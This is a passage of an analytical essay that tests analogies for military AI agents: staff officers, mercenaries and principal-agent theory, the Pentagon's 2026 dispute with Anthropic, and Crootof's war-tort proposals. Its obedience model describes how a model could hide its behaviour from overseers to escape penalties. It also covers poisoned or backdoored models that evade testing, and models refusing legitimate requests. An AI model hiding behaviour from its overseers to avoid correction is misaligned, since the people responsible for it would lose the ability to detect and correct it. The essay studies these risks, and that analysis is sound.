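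Replacing the drafters with software, like replacing soldiers, also removes people who might have refused, but this protection was never very strong on a staff. Lehmann and his colleagues mostly wrote what Hitler wanted, though some tried to soften the wording. If the army keeps the agents' logs, software may make the crimes easier to prove, because the logs would record each request and the name of the officer who made it.

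### Questions, dissent and reputation

A commander who doubts a recommendation can ask the intelligence officer how she knows, listen for hesitation, and send her to check. A language model also answers such questions, often fluently, but it generates the explanation on request, and the explanation may not describe what led to the recommendation. People give false reasons for their choices too. It is safer to have the agent cite the reports it used, because an officer can read them. Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend audit trails for the same purpose.

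They also mention an old saying that plans are worthless but planning is priceless. Officers who have argued all night about a plan know why it avoids a certain bridge, so they can adapt when the enemy blows up a different one, but an officer who received the plan from an agent ten minutes ago knows only what is in it. Jensen accepts that many users will let a model replace their own critical thinking unless the army trains them better.

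Good staff officers also tell the commander when his plan is bad, and Thunderforge's designers want software to do some of this. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* describes several agents that criticise a war plan from different military angles and point out weaknesses the human planners missed. Software might do this better than staff officers, who risk their next promotion when they contradict a general.

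Language models have a similar fault for a different reason. Developers train them partly on what users like, so they tend to agree with the person they are talking to. Paul Scharre warns in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that military AI might feed analysts information that confirms what they already believe about the enemy. Using more agents helps less than it seems to, because agents built on the same model are likely to miss the same things. An agent's dissent is also easy to ignore, because a captain who dislikes its answer can rephrase his request until he gets another one. A staff officer can put her objection on record, refuse to draft the order or go to a higher headquarters.

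Commanders learn over months which of their officers are reliable and whose estimates are always too optimistic. The officers know this, and they know that a serious mistake may end their careers. Software doesn't face that risk, but an army can test it on a thousand past cases before anyone relies on it, which it cannot do with an officer. That record counts for less once the developer replaces the model. If a model's estimates are too optimistic, they also mislead every headquarters that uses it, rather than the single headquarters an officer serves.

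### The argument that the commander no longer judges

The staff comparison assumes that the commander still makes the decision that matters. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) denies this for agents built on language models that combine reports from many sensors into one picture, or that direct drones and other assets in a battle. She concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use them for these tasks in lethal operations now or in the foreseeable future. She accepts that other uses of AI agents may be compatible with human control, as may image recognition on a one-way attack drone, so the captain's planning agent would trouble her more than his drones.

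Four features make these agents useful, and in her view all four move judgement from people to the system:

- **Initiative.** Older software asks for human input at points that its designers fixed in advance. An agent decides for itself when to ask. If it remembers that tree shade once changed a vehicle's apparent colour, it may send another sensor to look, or accept a less certain identification.
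- **Interpretation.** The agent decides what an ambiguous report means. It also interprets its own instructions, so even a rule to consult a human in doubtful cases depends on what the model treats as doubtful.
- **Pursuit of goals.** The agent breaks an order into smaller tasks and reorders them as events change. "Stop the supply trucks" might become "watch the northern road", which the captain never said.
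- **Memory.** What the agent has seen before affects how it reads new information. It may treat two situations differently that look the same to an officer, who cannot easily tell whether it has made a mistake or knows something he does not.

Davidovic notes that governments and scholars disagree about what human judgement requires. She therefore proposes, as a minimum, that a human's judgement must be a meaningful part of the explanation of why an attack happened as it did. A force usually strikes one truck and not another because of the information it has about them. If an agent chose and interpreted that information, she argues, the officer's approval explains very little about the attack.

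She compares the officer to a prosecutor. A policeman tells the prosecutor that someone like the suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor charges the innocent suspect. Although the prosecutor signed the papers, the policeman's omission is the main explanation for the charge.

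Davidovic also considers whether human judgement at other stages would be enough. Engineers exercise judgement when they design and test the agent, but she thinks this is too remote from a particular strike, especially if the agent has since changed its plan several times. People could monitor the agent as it works, but it makes so many choices that they would need another AI system to keep track, and that system would have to interpret the agent's behaviour.

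An obvious reply is that generals have always been in the prosecutor's position. They decide on the basis of what their staffs choose to show them, and an intelligence officer who leaves out a report of refugees misleads a general just as the policeman misled the prosecutor. If this meant that the decision was no longer the general's, few generals since Napoleon would have made their own decisions.

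Davidovic can answer that the intelligence officer is a person. If the officer leaves out the report, a human judgement still explains the attack, and someone can ask her about it and punish her if she hid it. This is a good answer, but it changes the objection to one about nobody having made the selection, rather than about the commander relying on someone else's.

The best reply is to put human judgement back into the selection by having the captain, or his army, decide beforehand what the agent may not filter out. For example, ordinary code could send him the full text of every report that mentions civilians in a proposed search area, without a language model interpreting it. The agent could also be required to show him the strongest case for the area it ranked second. A person's decision would then explain why the captain saw the refugee report, and Davidovic asks only that human judgement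 be a meaningful part of the explanation. Her recommendations include safeguards that don't rely on a language model's interpretation. She regards a ban on these agents as unrealistic, and wants governments to rely less on human approval and more on testing and technical limits.

The reply has limits, because ordinary code can search for the word "civilians" but will miss "families walking east with carts". If a language model sorts the reports instead, a machine is again interpreting them. An officer could check a sample of what the agent discarded, but he would need a large one. If the agent discarded 2,000 reports and 20 of them mentioned refugees, an officer who read 50 at random would have only about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the 20.

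Time also limits this reply. Collins (2026) reports in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* that, in a 2025 Air Force experiment, two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battle problems in an hour. That is about 300 for each problem, where a human staff might offer three. The systems also ranked the solutions, and a commander in a hurry will look at the top of the list. The reply therefore works best for deliberate planning, where officers have hours to question the agent and read its sources. It is much weaker for choosing targets in the middle of a battle, the use that worries Davidovic most. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces already use language-model agents in that role.

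## The view that military AI is an agent with interests of its own, like a mercenary

Military AI raises a worry similar to the one raised by mercenaries. A commander can usually assume that his staff officers want him to win. A mercenary captain may be just as capable, but he has his own reasons for fighting, and his employer must work out when those reasons will lead him to do something other than try to win. An AI agent may likewise plan very well and still tend towards something its users did not ask for, and the company that built it may have aims that differ from the army's.

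Few writers explicitly call military AI a mercenary. The view draws on old arguments about hired troops, the economics of delegation, research on how governments control their armies, and AI researchers' work on misalignment. Less existing law applies to this comparison than to the others. Article 47 of Additional Protocol I defines a mercenary partly by his desire for private gain, and denies him the right to be a combatant or a prisoner of war. Software doesn't desire private gain and has no right to either status. The comparison is mainly useful for identifying what can go wrong between an employer and a capable delegate.

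### Machiavelli on hired troops

The Florentine official Niccolò Machiavelli argued in *The Prince* that hired troops are useless and dangerous. He thought their pay was enough to keep them in camp but too little to make them willing to die. He also argued that an incompetent mercenary captain loses the war, while an employer cannot trust a brilliant one, who will seek his own greatness by turning on his employer or attacking people the employer wanted left alone. By this argument, skill makes a disloyal delegate more dangerous, and AI researchers worry about capable but misaligned systems for the same reason.

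In August 1499 Paolo Vitelli, a mercenary captain hired by Florence, breached the walls of Pisa with his guns but held his men back from the assault. The Florentines suspected treachery and beheaded him. He may have been a traitor or merely cautious. His employers could see that he had stopped the attack but not why. Machiavelli argued that victory would also have been a problem, because Florence would then have had to obey Vitelli to keep him from joining its enemies.

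Machiavelli wanted to replace mercenaries with an army of citizens. He helped raise one for Florence, but it broke when Spanish troops stormed Prato in 1512. A state that built all its own AI models might face a similar choice between loyalty and skill if its engineers were less able than those at the leading companies.

Modern employers have had similar problems. Russia could disown the mercenaries of its Wagner Group, but could not rely on them to obey. *Mercenaries and War* (McFate, 2019) opens with a battle in Syria in February 2018, when a column with Russian tanks attacked about 30 American special operations soldiers at a gas plant. The attackers included Wagner mercenaries, but Russian commanders told the Americans that the column was not theirs. In 2023 Wagner's leader quarrelled with the defence ministry, seized a military headquarters in southern Russia and sent his men towards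 Moscow.

### What Baker takes from the comparison

The ethicist Deane-Peter Baker makes the most direct comparison between autonomous weapons and mercenaries in *The Robot Dogs of War* (2021). Baker thinks science fiction is a poor guide to these weapons and looks instead to mercenaries, the proverbial dogs of war, and to the real dogs that armies use. A later book by Baker, built on the same comparison, sorts the ethical problems into three groups: trust and reliability, control and accountability, and motivation and dignity.

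These objections to autonomous weapons are all familiar from arguments about mercenaries. Critics of mercenaries say that employers cannot trust them not to desert or change sides, and critics of autonomous weapons say that commanders cannot trust a machine to behave as expected. Mercenaries often work outside the military chain of command and the reach of military courts, and a military court cannot try a drone. People also condemn mercenaries for killing for money, and some critics say that a drone, which has no motive at all, affronts the dignity of the people it kills.

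Baker concludes that some of the most common objections to autonomous weapons are overstated, misguided or dependent on outside circumstances. He therefore uses the comparison largely to defend these weapons, although most people would take the word "mercenary" as a warning.

His conclusion is most convincing on motives. Regular soldiers also fight for pay or because the state conscripted them, and the rules on attacks do not require a noble motive. The comparison with dogs helps with the question of trust, because a handler needs a dog to be reliable, not honourable, and can test its reliability through training and trials. The same approach works for the captain's drones if the trials are realistic. It works less well for a planning agent, because a language model may behave differently when its input suggests a test.

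### Hidden information and hidden action

Hidden information, one of the two parts into which economists divide the principal-agent problem, is what the delegate knows and the employer does not, often before the employer hires anyone. Italian cities paid mercenary captains by the number of men they brought, so the captains had a reason to exaggerate. The cities responded with musters, where officials counted the men and inspected the horses.

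Hidden action is what the delegate does when the employer cannot watch. The employer sees the result but cannot tell how much is due to the delegate's choices and how much to bad luck. Florence had this problem at Pisa. The captain in the invented case has it too, because he sees the search area his agent proposes but not how it treated the alternatives.

Employers can respond by screening candidates, monitoring work, paying for results and punishing misconduct, but all of these measures have drawbacks. An officer who checks every step of an agent's work saves no time by using it, and a delegate who earns a bonus for one result may neglect everything else.

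A mercenary captain knows how many of his soldiers exist, so an employer can offer him terms that reward him for reporting the number honestly. The developer of a military AI may not know what its training has produced, and what the model outputs about itself may be wrong. The army may have nobody to buy this information from, and has to look for it through tests.

### When does an agent obey?

Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, applied principal-agent theory to the armed forces in *Armed Servants* (2003). Elected civilians are the principal and the military is the agent. Feaver calls obedience "working" and its opposite "shirking". Officers shirk when they pursue their own preferences instead of the civilians', even if they are diligent. For example, they might exaggerate the number of troops needed for an operation they dislike, or leak their objections to the press.

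In Feaver's account, civilians decide how closely to watch the military. Officers decide whether to work or shirk, depending partly on how likely they think civilians are to catch and punish shirking. Feaver also holds that civilians have a right to be wrong, so officers may advise against a bad policy but may not block it.

In a simplified version of his model, an agent gains *g* by disobeying but suffers a penalty *c* if the principal catches it, which happens with probability *p*. The agent obeys if *p* × *c* > *g*. If the gain is 2 and the penalty is 10, the chance of detection must exceed 20% for the agent to obey. At 25%, the expected penalty is 2.5 and the agent obeys, but at 15% it is only 1.5 and the agent disobeys.

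Supervision and punishment can partly replace each other. If civilians detect only 10% of disobedience, they need a penalty above 20 to deter it. The penalty must also be credible. If officers expect civilians to punish only half of what they detect, the chance of detection must rise from 20% to 40%. Feaver thought American officers shirked more in the 1990s partly because they expected less punishment.

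Now suppose that penalties mean nothing to the agent, so *c* is zero. The expected penalty is then zero even if detection is certain, so supervision can help only by stopping a bad action before it takes effect. If the agent takes each of 1,000 chances to disobey and the army's checks catch a quarter of the attempts in time, 750 succeed. An officer who feared a penalty of 10 would make no attempts at the same detection rate. To limit the agent to ten successes, the army would have to catch 99% of its attempts in time.

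The army can also reduce *g*. For software, "gain" is shorthand for how strongly training has favoured some outputs over others, and the model need not want anything. Developers can retrain a model so that it no longer favours the wrong output, and the army can choose a different model or limit what the agent can do. These measures are closer to a weapons review than to military discipline.

A model might also behave as if it had something to lose, such as its current training. Threatening to retrain it would then raise *c* above zero, but would also give it a reason to hide its behaviour. Suppose the penalty is 10 and hiding cuts the chance of detection from 30% to 15%. The expected penalty falls from 3 to 1.5, which is below the gain of 2, so the threat no longer deters the model. Human agents also hide things to avoid penalties, but armies have long experience of how they do it.

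### The model and its supplier

A military AI system can have divided loyalties because of its training or because of its supplier. The remedies are different.

Training gives a model tendencies to respond in certain ways. Some are accidental. Others are deliberate, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but may still be wrong for a particular user. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work. The refusals occurred because Anthropic had trained the model for the general public, not because anyone had been disloyal. A disease agency has legitimate reasons to ask questions that would be alarming from a stranger.

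The supplier is a company with shareholders, other customers and sometimes moral views. Armies already rely on military contractors that have interests of their own. Dickinson, in *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors*, describes how the use of contractors has grown alongside unmanned and autonomous weapons, because contractors help to develop and operate them. She argues that the combination makes war politically easier to wage and so upsets the division of power between the president and Congress. On her account, contractors can weaken democratic control even if they do exactly what the executive asks.

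Machiavelli thought auxiliaries, troops borrowed from another ruler, were more dangerous than mercenaries because they arrive united and already obey someone else. A supplier that still controls its product after delivery creates a similar risk. Ukraine depended on Starlink, a satellite service run by Elon Musk's company. Musk wrote in 2023 that he had refused an emergency request to activate it as far as Sevastopol, in Crimea, for what he took to be an attack on the Russian fleet.

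An army can use contracts, penalties and competition to deal with a disloyal supplier, because a company wants to make money and its managers want to stay out of prison. The obedience calculation therefore applies fairly well to suppliers. Contracts do much less to control a model's dispositions, because a supplier can sign any clause in good faith without knowing which ones the model acquired in training.

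### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Pentagon officials accused Anthropic of disloyalty and argued that the company might build its own judgements into Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the dispute in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received clearance for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

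The Pentagon used a special version of Claude called Claude Gov. Its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

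#### The company's case

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave reliability as one of two kinds of reason for the company's limits on Claude. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably, and that it might collect more about Americans than its user intended if used for surveillance. He told officials that the company based the limits on what it knew about its models and was not second-guessing how the military ran its operations.

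The other reason was moral. Anthropic thought that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". This argument resembles a contractor's refusal to do certain jobs more than a crane maker's warning about the maximum load, which is closer to the reliability argument. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

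#### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

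Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations and announced that no military contractor could do business with it. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the government normally reserves this label for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

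Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the official reasons in a four-page memo. He described Claude as a black box controlled by "a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors, and warned that Anthropic could disable or change it during an operation. He also complained that the company wanted to approve operational decisions. He later explained that its leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to a limit.

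Michael added that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. In a later court filing, the government said it feared that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments", which would not require access during operations.

Some of the government's conduct is hard to reconcile with this fear. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The Pentagon also used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, although it may have had no replacement ready.

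#### The litigation

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each law. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the designation it was reviewing. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges considered one company's financial losses less serious than having courts manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

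On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had not given the company a chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read it as covering covert acts, not an open refusal to accept contract terms.

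Her findings also bear on whether Anthropic resembles the owner of Starlink. The company provided unrebutted evidence that it cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, change a deployed model or shut it down. To update a model, Anthropic must deliver an entirely new one, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before approving. The government dropped its warning about a shutdown during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new model. It also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other black-box model.

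Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin had given too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

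On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing national security tasks. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

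The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because its case concerned a different law. That law also covers a supplier who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority read "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

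Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November and denied that the case raised broad legal questions. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018. By the start of December there were no reports of a decision.

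The Pentagon had planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions go beyond the two limits Anthropic was defending in February. Michael also said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities".

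#### Was Anthropic like a mercenary?

The majority's remark about what Anthropic does, rather than why, is sound principal-agent theory. An employer needs to predict what a delegate will do, and noble motives do not necessarily make that easier. If a mercenary captain refuses to storm a town because he pities the people inside, his employer still lacks a force to attack it. Feaver's principle that civilians have a right to be wrong also supports the Pentagon's position on who should decide how the armed forces fight.

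But Feaver was writing about officers, who already serve the government, whereas a company can normally decline a contract. Anthropic also stated its limits openly, which is the opposite of hidden action. Florence would have been better off if Vitelli had written into his contract that he would not storm Pisa, because the city could have hired someone else. Anthropic's open limits gave the Pentagon a good reason to change suppliers but a weaker reason to expect sabotage.

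The fear of a poisoned model deserves more attention, because tests can miss behaviour that a developer has deliberately hidden. A company that objects to autonomous weapons also has more reason than others to tamper with a model. However, if caught, it would risk losing its government business, damaging its reputation and facing criminal charges. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had planned any such tampering.

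The government's concession that other models are equally opaque matters more for military policy than for the lawsuit. If officials cannot find hidden tendencies in Claude, they cannot find them in a competitor's model either. A supplier that accepts all lawful uses has promised not to interfere, but it has not shown that its model will do what officers ask. Under the mercenary analogy, an army that checks only its suppliers' loyalty is hiring mercenary captains based on their agents' references.

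### Where the comparison fails

The army pays the company, not the model, so it cannot make the model try harder by offering a bonus or win back its loyalty by settling what it owes. This removes the most familiar reason mercenaries change sides and the most familiar way to keep them.

Unlike a mercenary, a model also cannot quit or leave when its contract ends, though it may refuse a task or do it badly. If the supplier stops delivering new versions, the army still has a working model, although an ageing one. Copying creates a risk that mercenaries do not, because an enemy who steals a model can use it while the original owner still has it, so the same model could plan for both sides.

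A mercenary captain already has his own ambitions when an army hires him, whereas a developer shapes a model's dispositions through training. If developers could do this precisely, the model itself would have no divided loyalty to manage. They cannot yet do so, and the army usually depends on the supplier to train the model. Each improvement in training therefore gives the supplier more influence over how the army's software behaves, so the comparison with mercenaries becomes less apt and the comparison with contractors more so.

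Finally, copies of a model may fail together. Suppose a general hires ten mercenary companies, each with an independent 5% chance of deserting. The chance that at least one will desert is about 40%, but the chance that all ten will is about one in ten trillion. If he instead uses ten copies of one model with a 5% chance of failing, in the same situation, and the copies always behave alike, there is a 5% chance that all ten will fail, and otherwise none will.

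Real cases lie between these extremes, because mercenaries talk to one another and copies of a model receive different information. The average number of failures is the same in both examples, but an army can usually survive the loss of one company in ten. To get similar protection from software, the army would need models that differ in their training, preferably from different suppliers, and would have to test each one separately.

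## The view that no existing analogy fits

Each comparison so far fits some parts of the captain's system but not others. Crootof, an American legal scholar, concludes that states should stop searching for a better comparison and write new law. In her view, a lawyer who calls the system a "weapon" or "combatant" has largely decided whether an army may deploy it before looking at what it does.

### Where the four comparisons fail

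Calling an autonomous system a weapon understates its capacity for independent action. Crootof accepts that existing law is adequate for most systems now in use, because armies use them in predictable environments or keep a person in control. She expects more trouble in varied environments. Testers could examine a system built for outer space fairly thoroughly, since little changes there, but a ground vehicle may meet conditions they didn't anticipate. If such a system unexpectedly destroys a hospital, lawyers who class it as a weapon will treat the destruction as an accident, and the victims will bear the loss.

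People who call the system a combatant make the opposite mistake. Armies teach soldiers the law assuming they already have common sense and the basic morality of people who grew up in a society, which programmers cannot assume of a machine. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed a program that would block a weapon from firing unless the law of war and the rules of engagement allowed it, but someone would have to work out in advance how it should handle every situation. A soldier also keeps some will of his own even when tricked or threatened, but a machine may not, because its operators can switch it to a mode they control, developers can rewrite its code, and an enemy hacker may take it over completely.

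Child soldiers and animals seem to be closer analogies for AI. Both can act independently and unpredictably. Animals cannot form the criminal intent required for a war crime, and young children arguably cannot either.

Under the Rome Statute, it is a war crime to recruit children under 15 or use them to fight. The International Criminal Court cannot try anyone who was under 18 at the time of the crime, and countries set their own minimum ages for criminal responsibility, from seven to sixteen. Even if no court can try the child, a court can convict the commander of using child soldiers. Crootof points out that the commander's liability depends on the ban, which states adopted to protect children, a reason that does not apply to drones.

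This shows that the reason for the ban does not apply to machines, but states could still copy its structure by making it a crime to field certain autonomous weapons at all. A commander who fielded one would then be guilty whatever the weapon did. States would need a different reason for such a ban, and Crootof doubts they will give up weapons this useful.

She considers animals the best comparison in many ways. A handler can train a dog but cannot teach it the law, and armies deal with its unpredictability by limiting how they use it. In the Second World War the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks. The dogs practised on Soviet tanks, which ran on diesel, while German tanks ran on petrol. In battle the dogs followed the familiar smell to the Soviet tanks. AI developers have a similar problem when a system learns to respond to a different feature of its training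 data from the one they intended.

However, there is almost no law on animals in combat. The only reference Crootof finds in the treaties on the conduct of war is a ban on booby-traps attached to animals or their carcasses. If a dog carried an explosive under a school bus by mistake, it is unclear whether anyone would be held responsible. The dog handler convicted over Abu Ghraib had directed his dog, so his case does not resolve who, if anyone, is responsible for a dog's mistake. A lawyer who classed drones with dogs would therefore find few rules to apply beyond the general ones on attacks.

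All four comparisons are also to things with a single body. The US Navy's LOCUST project launched up to 30 small drones that communicated with one another to fly in formation. Crootof imagines a much larger system of widely spread sensors, unmanned aircraft and boats, and central software. Reviewers might find that no part was an autonomous weapon, although the parts together could find and attack targets. Malware has no body and can copy itself from one computer to another.

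Existing law can partly deal with this, because a state can review a whole network as a method of warfare. But someone first has to notice that parts bought separately, perhaps by different services, now work as one system.

Crootof wants to supplement existing law rather than replace it. States would agree on how to train and review increasingly independent systems, who is responsible for their accidents, and how much human oversight any attack requires. In a shorter version of her argument on the legal website Just Security, she suggests a "Convention on Certain Unconventional Warfighters". She wants states to negotiate it outside the CCW because discussing these systems in a forum on conventional weapons encourages delegates to think of them as weapons. She admits the political and practical obstacles are significant.

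### War torts

Crootof's most detailed proposal, in *War Torts* (2016), deals with accidents. A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Courts use tort law mainly to make the defendant repair the harm, so a defendant may have to pay without being guilty of a crime. Crootof notes that modern tort law developed when the machines of the Industrial Revolution began to injure large numbers of strangers by accident, and she proposes an equivalent for war. A war tort would be a serious violation of international humanitarian law for which a state would be responsible, whether or not anyone had criminal intent.

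Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, states already owe compensation for violations. For autonomous weapons, Crootof would add strict liability, under which the state pays even if everyone involved took reasonable care. Under negligence, the usual alternative, the victim has to show that someone was careless. In the invented case, the families would have to find out whether the people who labelled the training pictures, the developers, the reviewers or the captain were at fault, and the army would hold most of the evidence. Under strict liability, they would only have to show that the drone belonged to the state and that its attack was a serious violation that killed their relatives. The state could defend itself by proving that the victims had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

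Strict liability also gives a state a reason to use the weapon less often. Suppose each flight has a one in 500 chance of causing a wrongful death, and a tribunal awards $1 million per death. Each flight then adds an expected cost of $2,000 under strict liability, so the army should skip any flight worth less than that. A careful army would pay nothing under a negligence rule, however often it flew.

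These figures are invented, and real awards might be too small to change what armies do. By one count that Crootof cites, the United States paid injured civilians and the families of the dead in Afghanistan and Iraq about $32 million between 2001 and spring 2007, a tiny fraction of what the two wars cost.

Victims would also need somewhere to sue. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that consent, and in 2016 only 72 of the 193 UN members accepted its compulsory jurisdiction. Crootof therefore suggests a special tribunal limited to autonomous weapons, which states might find less threatening. Few victims could afford to sue a state, and their own governments might have political reasons not to, so independent officials would bring cases for them, much as prosecutors do in criminal courts. A country could also act alone by opening its own courts to such claims.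 *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof 2023) considers other possibilities, including claims commissions and victims' funds.

The 2016 proposal has a gap because a war tort requires a violation of the law, and whether lawyers find one can depend on the analogy they choose. Lawyers who class the drone as a weapon will examine the captain's decision, which may have been lawful. Lawyers who judge the drone as they would a soldier might find a violation if it made a mistake that no careful soldier would have made. Crootof attributes the drone's acts to the state under either analogy, but this doesn't establish whether the acts were unlawful. A second article, *War Torts* (Crootof 2022), closes the gap with a proposal that would make states pay for lawful acts that harm civilians as well as unlawful ones.

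### What states would object to

Past claims give some idea of the objections states are likely to raise. On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. In Crootof's account, the ship's Aegis combat system mislabelled the airliner as an F-14 fighter, and the crew authorised it to fire despite data suggesting the plane was no threat. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction, then settled in 1996 by paying the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting fault.

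The United States had offered the families compensation soon after the attack, but it would not admit fault while Iran was calling it a crime and a massacre. Crootof infers that states may object less to paying than to accepting moral blame. If so, they might welcome a way to accept responsibility without being called criminals.

The evidence also fits a less hopeful reading, that states like to control what they pay. Many armies make voluntary *ex gratia* payments and set the amount themselves. *Compensation for civilian casualties in armed conflicts and theory of liability* describes states as reluctant to admit legal liability for damage in war. Hathaway and Squires (2026) write in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* that victims often receive nothing even when a state has acted unlawfully. Crootof herself mentions the discouraging precedent of treaties on liability for environmental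 damage across borders. States have negotiated more than a dozen, but few have entered into force.

States can also object on principle to paying for lawful attacks. Abraham (2019) provides the argument in *Tort Liability for Belligerent Wrongs*, though Abraham wants more liability than states now accept. State immunity and an exception for combatant activities currently block most civilian claims. Abraham would let civilians sue under ordinary domestic tort law, but only where the attacker broke the law of war. Abraham argues that a lawful attack may harm a civilian without wronging her, just as a restaurant that opens next to a café and takes its customers harms the café owner without wronging him.

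Governments that had to accept some liability would probably prefer this version, because they could avoid paying by following rules that already bind them. If the captain had obeyed the law, though, it would not help the three victims' families. Abraham accepts that a state could still pay them through a compensation fund or social insurance, neither of which requires a finding that anyone did wrong.

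Ronen warns in *Avoid or compensate?* that a nearly strict rule is likely to disrupt the existing balance of interests in the law of war. If the rule covered only autonomous weapons, an army that had to pay for every mistaken drone strike but owed nothing for lawful artillery fire could save money by using artillery, even where the shells would kill more civilians. The 2022 proposal avoids this problem because it does not single out autonomous weapons, but it would cost states far more, so they are less likely to agree to it.

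Crootof replies that states may not be able to avoid liability for long. After a terrible accident, people will demand that someone be held responsible, and courts may stretch criminal law to find a culprit, so she thinks states should prefer to pay. She is probably right about the public pressure, but a powerful state can often keep its officers out of foreign courts, so it may decide to take the risk.

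### Agency spread across people and software

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies how people work with machines, and Jutta Weber reject the analogies for a different reason. In a 2016 book chapter, they argued that autonomy comes from the way people and machines are arranged together and does not belong to either alone. On this view, it is a mistake to ask what the machine is, because the answer would not explain how the arrangement produces an attack.

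*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) applies a similar idea to current military software. Bode defines human agency as the capacity to decide and act. She describes agency as distributed because it emerges from interaction between people and AI and cannot be understood by studying either alone. She does not think machines have agency independent of people, since people design the software, label its data and refine it. Some arrangements of people and AI leave more room for human decisions than others.

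In the invented case, the people who labelled pictures of trucks influenced what the drone would attack, as did the developers who set the software's confidence threshold for a strike and the analysts whose reports the planning agent read. None of them picked out the car, and neither did the captain or the crew.

Bode also criticises dividing work according to lists of what humans and machines each do best, a method that a 2018 British defence paper uses as its guiding principle. Such lists assume that these strengths stay the same however the work is divided, but giving a task to a machine can create new weaknesses. For example, a person who only has to watch a machine finds it hard to stay alert.

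She argues that rules requiring a human at the end of the process draw attention away from earlier stages, such as preparing the data. Life-cycle models of control cover research and development, testing, use, evaluation, and reuse or retirement. Regulators who adopted this approach could require checks on the labelling of training data, limit how many recommendations one officer handles in an hour, and make the army record every software update. After a mistaken strike, investigators would examine the screen layout and the length of the officer's shift as well as the officer's decision. Air accident investigators already work in a similar way.

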